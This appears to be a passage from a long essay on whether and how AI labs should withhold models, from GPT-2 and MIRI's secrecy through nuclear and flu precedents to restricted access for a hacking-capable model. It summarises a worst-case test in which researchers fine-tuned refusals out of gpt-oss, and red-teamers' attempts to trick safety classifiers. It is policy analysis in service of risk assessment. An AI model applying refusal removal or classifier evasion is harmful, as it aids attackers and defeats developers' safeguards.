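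In September 2019, Salesforce, a business software company, went further by releasing its full 1.6-billion-parameter language model, CTRL, at once rather than in stages. Users could set the style of the model's text with more than 50 control codes, which were keywords such as "Horror" or "Reviews". Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* acknowledges that people might misuse the model, but says that, as in information security, "it is necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that researchers can guard against misuse.

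Salesforce did take precautions before and after release. Its technical paper, *CTRL* (2019), calls openness and replicability "central aspects of the scientific ethos" and reports that the team asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release plan, worked through scenarios of malicious use, attached a code of conduct, and gave users an email address for reporting what they were doing with the model. The paper admits that the code of conduct had no legal force. The reports sent to the email address would come mostly from people who were not misusing the model.

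CTRL also weakened one of Zellers's arguments. Zellers had written that existing generators were fairly safe because propagandists need text that stays on message, which the models could not reliably produce. CTRL's main advertised feature was control over the output. An argument that a model is harmless because it cannot yet do something may hold for only a few months.

Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had changed his argument during the year. As Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, he first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous, and later defended CTRL's release by arguing that their dangers called for more openness. Zellers used both arguments at once. They can be consistent if today's models are weak and researchers should use the time to prepare for stronger ones. But someone who would release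 a weak model because it is harmless and a strong one because defenders need it has not yet described a model that should stay private, which Zhang's test at least does.

### Academics, adversaries and corporate giants

Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, told Axios that OpenAI's partial release felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought it was too early to withhold any research. "We're still very far away from the risks," Anandkumar said. In a discussion with OpenAI staff that VentureBeat covered, Anandkumar argued that secrecy would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, while malicious groups could rebuild the model from OpenAI's paper and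 blog post.

This argument depends on the price of replication. At $35,000, a government or a criminal business can easily train its own model and most students cannot, so withholding obstructs students more than likely attackers. Leading models have since become much more expensive to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices. At that price, academics need published weights even more, but so do most attackers.

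EFF also worried about concentrated power. A few private laboratories already had most of the computing power and data, and they had commercial reasons to keep their code and datasets to themselves. The custom of openness put some social pressure on them to publish. If a respected laboratory abandoned the custom, citing safety, others could do the same, and the field might come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics full access.

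Kapoor and colleagues describe another kind of concentrated control. The maker of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not do for everyone who uses it, whereas people with the weights can change its behaviour to suit their own needs and values. Reliance on a few models may also spread their faults. The paper compares this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because so many contained similar processors. Open weights help with these problems more than with concentration in the industry as a whole, since a few companies would still supply the chips. People who can change a model can also remove its safety training.

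### Marginal risk

In 2019, people who favoured withholding GPT-2 often listed harmful things that it could be used for, and their opponents replied that people could do those things already. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included staff of organisations that publish open models, tried to settle such disputes with a systematic way to assess marginal risk, the harm that a model adds. OpenAI had weighed this informally for GPT-2. The group compared open models with closed ones and with older technology, such as web search. A model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

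They propose six steps for answering the question, and work through them for two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding security flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers or state-backed groups look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one chat bot had produced over 100,000 images |
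| Assess existing defences | Defenders scan their own software, build in several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws | Social media platforms and a non-profit take down known images |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, less skill needed, documented victims |
| Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Nobody can recall the models, some of which run on a phone, but platforms can act against the images |
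| State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep access to the best tools and invest in them | People will go on misusing models that are already public, partly on private or anonymous services |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images. The first judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that better models would not help attackers more than defenders. The second shows that assessing marginal risk does not always favour openness, even though most of the group were sympathetic to openness.

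Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Some had described a threat without asking how common it already was, or had ignored existing defences. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies did not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger. Someone who publishes by default will take that as permission to release, while a more cautious person will want the missing research done first. The framework does not settle this disagreement. It has no way to weigh benefits against harms, and it covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

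### Testing gpt-oss before its release

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first asked whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach what the company's safety rules define as "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also considered marginal risk by asking whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

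Developers usually check whether a model refuses dangerous requests. This is a poor measure of the risk from open weights, because users can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. They assumed a technically skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to almost never refuse, without making it less capable. They then trained one copy to do well at biology using web searches, and another to solve hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release either copy.

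The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it now answered questions that the original had refused. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level. It scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests, and it still could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

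Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking. The model wasted time and gave up on promising approaches, and no version of it beat o3. In tests, no model ever broke into a simulated computer network without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues found that the biology copy was generally the strongest open model they tested, but that on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability, and OpenAI released it.

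This test was much more demanding than anything OpenAI did with GPT-2, because it measured what a determined attacker could make the model do. The researchers did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so those models, which were already in circulation, were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested. That strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss's marginal risk.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, as with GPT-2's staged release, is that small increases add up. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely than it was with existing models. A developer who tolerates a 10% increase would approve every release, but after ten the attack would be about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level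 of total risk before measuring additions to it. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning.

The gpt-oss results show that a release can add only a little to a level of capability that is already high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical laboratory knowledge. Comparisons with closed models can also hide how capable open models are becoming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that open models are consistently 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An open model that far behind will nearly always look modest by comparison, even though its maker cannot withdraw it or monitor its use.

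OpenAI's High level was a partial answer, because it set a limit that did not move when rivals released new models. Models were already close to that limit. Weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. If a rival publishes such a model first, the two tests will conflict, because a second release would add little risk but would still exceed the limit. A developer also needs good comparisons to apply either test to a series of releases, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have.

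## The case for holding research back

Defenders of withholding think that people who publish by default misplace the burden of proof when they ask whoever withholds a result to show that it is dangerous. A laboratory that withholds a harmless model can still release it later, but it cannot take back a harmful one after release. Defenders also doubt that anyone can prove a danger in advance, when the technology is new and nobody has had a chance to misuse it.

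### Information hazards

Eight years before GPT-2, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry behind withholding research the name "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Knowledge of how to mass-produce fake news may therefore be an information hazard, although fake news itself is not, because it is false.

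Three of the types of hazard Bostrom identified bear on AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a capable person can work them out. Merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try. An attention hazard can arise even from public information, because someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and experts who discuss the most worrying ones make the choice easier.

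By these definitions, OpenAI reduced the data hazard by withholding the weights, but it probably increased the attention hazard by publicizing the idea, which it also described in a technical paper. OpenAI later blamed press coverage for much of the talk about misuse on extremist forums. Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary may infer that a secret is valuable. Avoiding all three hazards would have required saying nothing about GPT-2, a far more secretive policy than the one OpenAI chose.

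Bostrom's paper catalogues the possible harms of sharing information. He did not recommend secrecy, and he left open how those harms compare with the benefits.

### Openness and the race to advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom weighed the benefits and risks of openness, focusing mostly on superintelligent systems that their makers might fail to control. He concluded that the balance depends on what a developer is open about. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, provided that it did not give away too much else. Openness about a project's goals and management also seemed good, because rivals who expect to benefit from a project's success have less reason to race against it. Openness about what systems could do had mixed effects, since it would help society prepare but might speed up the race.

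Bostrom worried most about openness in science and source code, mainly in the last stages before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their data and computing power, so more of them stay close to the front. Suppose the leader's system works but needs another six months of work on its controls. A developer with a year's lead can wait, but one with a month's lead has to skip the work or let a rival overtake it. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to skip it. Safety measures that slow a system down create the same problem. Well-meaning researchers could bring this about by publishing good work, even if no one uses it maliciously.

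The paper also argues that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI and lets outsiders look for safety problems. Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially useful for this because developers can more easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

Bostrom considered early openness much less risky than late openness, because anything published long before superintelligence would have spread by then anyway. A project could start open and close at the right moment. On a strict reading, this argument gives little support to withholding a text generator in 2019, unless superintelligence was already near. But closing later requires researchers to recognise the right moment and be able to change their habits when it comes.

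### MIRI stops publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most of its research private before OpenAI announced GPT-2. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of getting very capable AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (November 2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because release would have a specific benefit for safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

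Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance which ideas about alignment would also make AI more powerful, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for an answer to show how large the error can be, but it does not make computers faster. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but if they were like probability theory, publishing them might hasten the systems that MIRI feared. It could take many years to find out which they were.

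Soares also thought that the prospect of publication inhibited researchers, who avoided pursuing ideas they knew might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. The new policy let them share an idea with a colleague first and consider later whether to share it more widely.

Much of the case rested on practical concerns unrelated to danger. Soares thought that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to others and took time to explain. He compared them to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned the ideas into equations. Soares also expected withholding research to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less outside criticism, and would have less to show its donors.

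Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. MIRI had published some of its other work, but most of it was also still private by default. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities.

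When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It generated very little, because outsiders can't tell without seeing the withheld work whether secrecy damaged the research by shutting out critics, kept a dangerous idea out of circulation, or made no difference.

### A delay can end

Researchers can always release their work later, but they cannot rein it in once they have released it. This argument for holding research back doesn't depend on any theory about superintelligence. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, called it the Pandora's Box problem in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), published twelve days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

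Delaying release can be worthwhile even when a model is probably harmless, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model will do 10 units of good if it is harmless and 100 units of damage if it is not, and its maker puts the chance of damage at 10%. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. Now suppose that six months of testing would reveal whether the model is harmless, but the delay would reduce the good from 10 units to 8. The maker would then release the model only if it were harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × 8, or 7.2.

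Delaying publication helps only if the maker learns something from it. A maker who waits six months, learns nothing and publishes anyway can expect 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100, or −2.8, which is worse than publishing at once. The argument therefore supports delaying to run tests much more strongly than withholding the model without testing it. It also holds only if nobody else releases an equivalent model during the delay.

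Crootof also argued that because nobody can foresee every misuse of a new technology, a strict rule of withholding whatever might be harmful would hold back useful work indefinitely. A researcher who withholds work because publication can't be undone needs to decide beforehand what evidence would end the delay. OpenAI had not done this when it released its third version of GPT-2 in August 2019.

### Practising on a weak model

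Even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, withholding it might have been useful practice for handling a dangerous model later, since mistakes made with a weak model do much less harm. A field that has always published has no procedures for doing anything else. Its laboratories have no standard contracts for lending a model to outsiders, little experience of estimating misuse, and no established contacts at rival laboratories. If the first model that needs such arrangements is a dangerous one, people will have to improvise them while their competitors decide whether to cooperate.

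OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". Crootof thought OpenAI had started a much-needed discussion "regardless of whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold", and wanted the field to turn that discussion into shared norms.

She had two main reasons. First, few of the many new guidelines on AI ethics acknowledged that limited release might sometimes be right, so researchers had little to guide them. Second, researchers with a finished paper have careers and money at stake, which makes it easy for them to conclude that the paper is harmless. Principles agreed in advance would make the decision depend less on those interests.

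OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. Crootof's list of factors also covers accidents and gradual damage to political or economic structures. Other factors are how long a harm would last, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the victims would know they had been harmed, could trace the source and could get compensation. The last factor is what people would lose if the research stayed private. Crootof suggested that funders could require an assessment of these factors before awarding a grant, that peer reviewers could ask for one, and that the law could make developers liable for harm.

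A company could use these norms as a pretext, citing safety to protect a product. Crootof replied that researchers can explain what a system does and why they are withholding it without sharing everything. If the reasons are laughable, others will criticise them in public, and the norm will become clearer. This only partly answers Hugh Zhang's complaint about claims that nobody can test, because people who cannot run a model must trust its maker's account of the danger. Crootof's reply is more convincing when the maker also gives independent researchers access to the model.

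### The physicists' pact of 1939

Crootof pointed out that AI researchers could draw on long-running debates among nuclear physicists, biologists and cryptographers about what to publish. MIRI had looked into the physicists' case well before it stopped publishing. In April 2014, Grace interviewed a historian of nuclear secrecy about the physicist Leo Szilard (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) for a MIRI study of early efforts to avert predicted problems.

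Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom hit by a particle releases two more particles, each of which hits another atom. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. Szilard had predicted that action would seem "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work and considered secrecy alien to science.

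News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. By mid-March Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles a chain reaction would need. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and then, at Szilard's urging, asked it not to print them yet. Szilard's friends sent telegrams proposing a wider pact. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

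Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, the only other one doing a similar experiment, refused in early April. The group had already published its first result, did not believe that everyone would keep the pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. A mistaken news report had also suggested that Americans had already published. Columbia then let its papers appear after a delay of about three weeks. Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus releases, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

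A second attempt worked in 1940, when Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded other physicists to withhold theirs. Fermi had measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to hold it back. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and set up a committee of physicists to review papers on uranium. Within a few weeks the committee had complete control over American publications on fission, without government help. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* in Physics Today, government secrecy soon took over. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the details of the discovery of plutonium in December 1940 were not published until after the war.

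Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In the familiar account, German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes this. It argues that the German graphite, a form of carbon, contained so much boron that it was unsuitable, and that the Americans succeeded because they had exceptionally pure raw material. If so, Fermi's measurement would have helped Germany only by prompting a search for purer graphite.

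The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. According to a Russian biographical note, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that the West was working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend building an atomic bomb.

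AI laboratories face much the same competition as the physicists did. Several groups approach the same result, and whoever publishes first gets the credit, so a single refusal can undo an agreement to withhold research. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than reason that somebody else will publish anyway. The physicists' second attempt had advantages that AI researchers lack. A world war had begun, few laboratories could do the work, and one editor's office handled nearly every important American physics paper. AI researchers can post a preprint without asking an editor. Anyone who downloads a model's weights also has a working model, while readers of a paper on uranium still needed uranium and a factory.

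### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into a form that could multiply in bacteria.

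As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, seven months into the pause, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace most of it with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

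The biologists behind Asilomar, which is often held up as a model for AI, postponed experiments but did not keep any findings secret. They announced the danger in one of the world's most widely read journals. They worried mainly about a laboratory accident, which the laboratory's own staff could guard against. OpenAI was worried about what strangers would do with its model, so being careful in its own offices could not have solved the problem. Biologists also depended heavily on public grants, which a government could withdraw. Asilomar is a more useful model for AI in another respect, because the biologists acted on a suspicion, before anyone had been hurt, and loosened the rules once they knew more.

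### The bird flu papers

The closest precedent for GPT-2 is a dispute over H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

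In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions of two flu papers without the mutations and methods that would let others repeat the work. The journals held the papers while the argument continued. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause eventually lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way to get the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full, in May and June, after the original recommendation had delayed them by about six months.

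Like OpenAI, the board tried to separate a finding from the details needed to reproduce it, and struggled to arrange for trusted people to receive those details. But the board feared a pandemic, while OpenAI listed various nuisances and frauds. Anyone who wanted to misuse the flu papers would also have needed a specialist laboratory. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, whereas some viruses have no vaccine. Machine-written propaganda has no simple fix either, though it is much less deadly.

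The board also made its recommendation late, after the scientists had finished the experiments and written them up, and after Fouchier had described his results at a conference. It could delay the papers, but it could no longer influence whether or how anyone did the research.

### Was 2019 too early?

Anima Anandkumar and other critics thought that AI was still too far from posing serious risks to justify withholding research. They were largely right about GPT-2, since OpenAI found little misuse of it.

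Szilard's critics were right in 1935 too, because the reactions he was then considering could not have worked. But after news of fission reached New York in January 1939, physicists had less than three months to negotiate secrecy, much of it by telegram, before Joliot refused. A pact in 1935 would have required little sacrifice, since there was hardly anything to withhold. It might still have failed, because Joliot believed in open science on principle, but he would have had four years to consider it. AI researchers did not have much more time. In 2025, six years after GPT-2, OpenAI was testing whether a model it planned to give away could help people make biological weapons.

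Early caution has drawbacks. A laboratory that raises the alarm over a harmless model may find that fewer people listen the next time. The more alarming headlines about GPT-2 left out OpenAI's doubts about its decision. Practice at withholding research can also become habit, particularly if secrecy is profitable. For both reasons, the case for acting early supports a delay like GPT-2's, which lasted nine months and ended in a full release, more strongly than a policy like MIRI's, which had no end date.

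## The case for limited access between full release and secrecy

GPT-2's nine-month delay and MIRI's open-ended secrecy are two of many ways to hold research back. A laboratory can publish part of a system, publish all of it later, or let only some people use it. Advocates of limited access think a good combination of these measures can keep a dangerous ability away from most attackers while letting researchers and defenders use it. Critics doubt that companies will choose the right people, and object that outsiders can't check a company's claims about what it has built.

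### What, when and to whom

In 2019 Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that treating release as a yes-or-no question needlessly polarised the debate. They split the decision into what to release, when, and to whom.

What a laboratory should release depends partly on whose misuse it is worried about. Anyone can misuse a finished program, whereas code and weights help only people with some technical skill. Some researchers had published their code but deliberately made it hard for non-experts to use.

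A laboratory can time publication by a fixed schedule, as in staged release. It can also name a single date in advance, as security researchers do when they give a software company time to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. Or it can review its decision at regular intervals, such as every two months, or wait for a particular event, such as another group replicating the work. The advantage of waiting for a replication is that the laboratory releases the system at about the point where withholding it no longer protects anyone.

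A laboratory can give everyone access, judge applications one at a time, or clear people in advance to see all material up to a certain level of risk. Synthesia, a company that makes synthetic video, worked only with closely vetted clients. The developers of Grover, the fake-news generator, combined limits on content, timing and recipients by withholding only their largest model for about three months and sharing it with applicants in the meantime.

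Ovadya and Whittlestone listed several reasons why any combination might fail, and did not say which was best. Two pieces of research can be harmless separately and dangerous together, for example, and progress can come in steps so small that nobody can tell which one made the research dangerous. But they thought better procedures might make the field more open, because laboratories that lacked them were withholding entire systems. They particularly wanted a shared system for vetting applicants, since researchers who gave others access to their models were often checking strangers by "error-prone ad-hoc Googling".

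### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the options for release on a single scale, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman had been lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for people to download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
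| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with samples the developer has chosen | Gopher, a DeepMind language model |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface for making requests and seeing the results | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API (application programming interface) | A connection that lets their own software use the model | GPT-3 |
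| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | OPT-175B, a Meta language model |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model built by over 1,000 volunteers and researchers |

Outsiders can study a system more thoroughly towards the open end of the scale, and its maker has less control over what they do with it. The scale simplifies actual release decisions. Staged release concerns when a model is released rather than how people can access it, and GPT-2 had become downloadable by the end of 2019. Solaiman treats the choice of users separately, because a developer can restrict a hosted, API or downloadable model to selected people.

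Such restrictions work much better for a service than for a download, because a company can close a customer's account but cannot stop a researcher from passing on a file. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it published the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. A service still reveals some information, though less than a download does. Researchers worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API.

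A model's place on the scale is also a poor predictor of how many people will use it. Solaiman (2025) points out in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that open weights are of little use to someone without suitable hardware, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience, including criminals. Keeping the weights private is therefore not necessarily cautious if the company sells access to everyone.

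### GPT-3 and structured access

In June 2020, seven months after releasing the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI began offering its successor, GPT-3, through an API. Approved customers could send text to the model and build products on it, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, treated GPT-3 as an early example of a new way to handle risky AI. Structured access means letting people use a model through a service its maker controls, without giving them the weights. The maker has to limit who may use the model and for what, and also has to stop users from altering or copying it, which would let them get round those limits. Laboratories that print DNA to order do something similar when they screen orders and keep the printer.

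By this definition GPT-2 never had structured access. OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, thought this a poor way to control a dual-use technology, because people who receive too little cannot use it at all, while those who receive enough can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, so users had no working chatbot until they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete one.

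Offering a model as a service lets its developer allow some uses and forbid others. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as picking out keywords; those it banned, such as spam; and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could watch for violations, cut off offenders and change the rules later. In its 2021 documentation, OpenAI discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots, but by early 2023 it was running one itself, ChatGPT.

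Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had both commercial and safety motives for restricting access to GPT-3. This made GPT-3 a turning point in the history of withholding. OpenAI earned nothing by keeping GPT-2 from the public and had promised to reconsider after six months. Restricting GPT-3 made misuse harder and also gave people a reason to pay for access, so OpenAI no longer needed a plan for ending the restriction. Outsiders could not tell from the restriction alone which motive had mattered more.

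Shevlane responds to the complaint that limited access centralises power by arguing that publishing a model distributes less power than people suppose. Anyone who downloads the model can use it, but they gain no say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of the company. That answers the objection only where such a body exists, and in 2020 OpenAI was setting the rules for GPT-3 by itself.

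### Claude Mythos Preview

The fullest test of limited access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-signed the GPT-2 announcement when he was at OpenAI.

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

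An attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, and Mythos Preview's progress was more striking in exploitation. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Willison (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD repair in the system's public records and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old. Willison thought the caution was justified in this case, while remarking that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz.

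Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results, gives the model's cybersecurity skills as the main reason for restricting it. These skills help both people who repair software and people who attack it, and Anthropic wanted the defenders to have access first. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on what precautions a model needs, had not required the restriction, and it rated the catastrophic risks covered by the policy as low. Because Anthropic made the decision outside its own rules, no rule specified when the restriction should end.

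Anthropic named the defensive effort Project Glasswing. The launch partners were seven technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, an open-source non-profit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to search their own systems and widely used open-source software for flaws, fix what they found, and share what they learned. They could use their access only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

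This was vetted access, meaning structured access limited to people or organisations whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.

### One model, two products

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

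A week later Anthropic began selling the ability it had been withholding. It offered the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, checked requests to Fable. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, replied instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests. It lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for Glasswing members using Mythos 5.

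This approach depended on whether the classifiers worked. In Anthropic's tests, where nobody tried to trick them, they kept Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to trick them and found no universal method. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short first trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them. Partly to help catch them, it began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days.

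On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards that general release would need. Only a week later, on 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. Perhaps the work was nearly finished on 2 June, but outsiders had no published standard to compare the safeguards with. In April Anthropic had said only that safeguards must "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", without saying how reliably. OpenAI had not published such a standard in August 2019 either.

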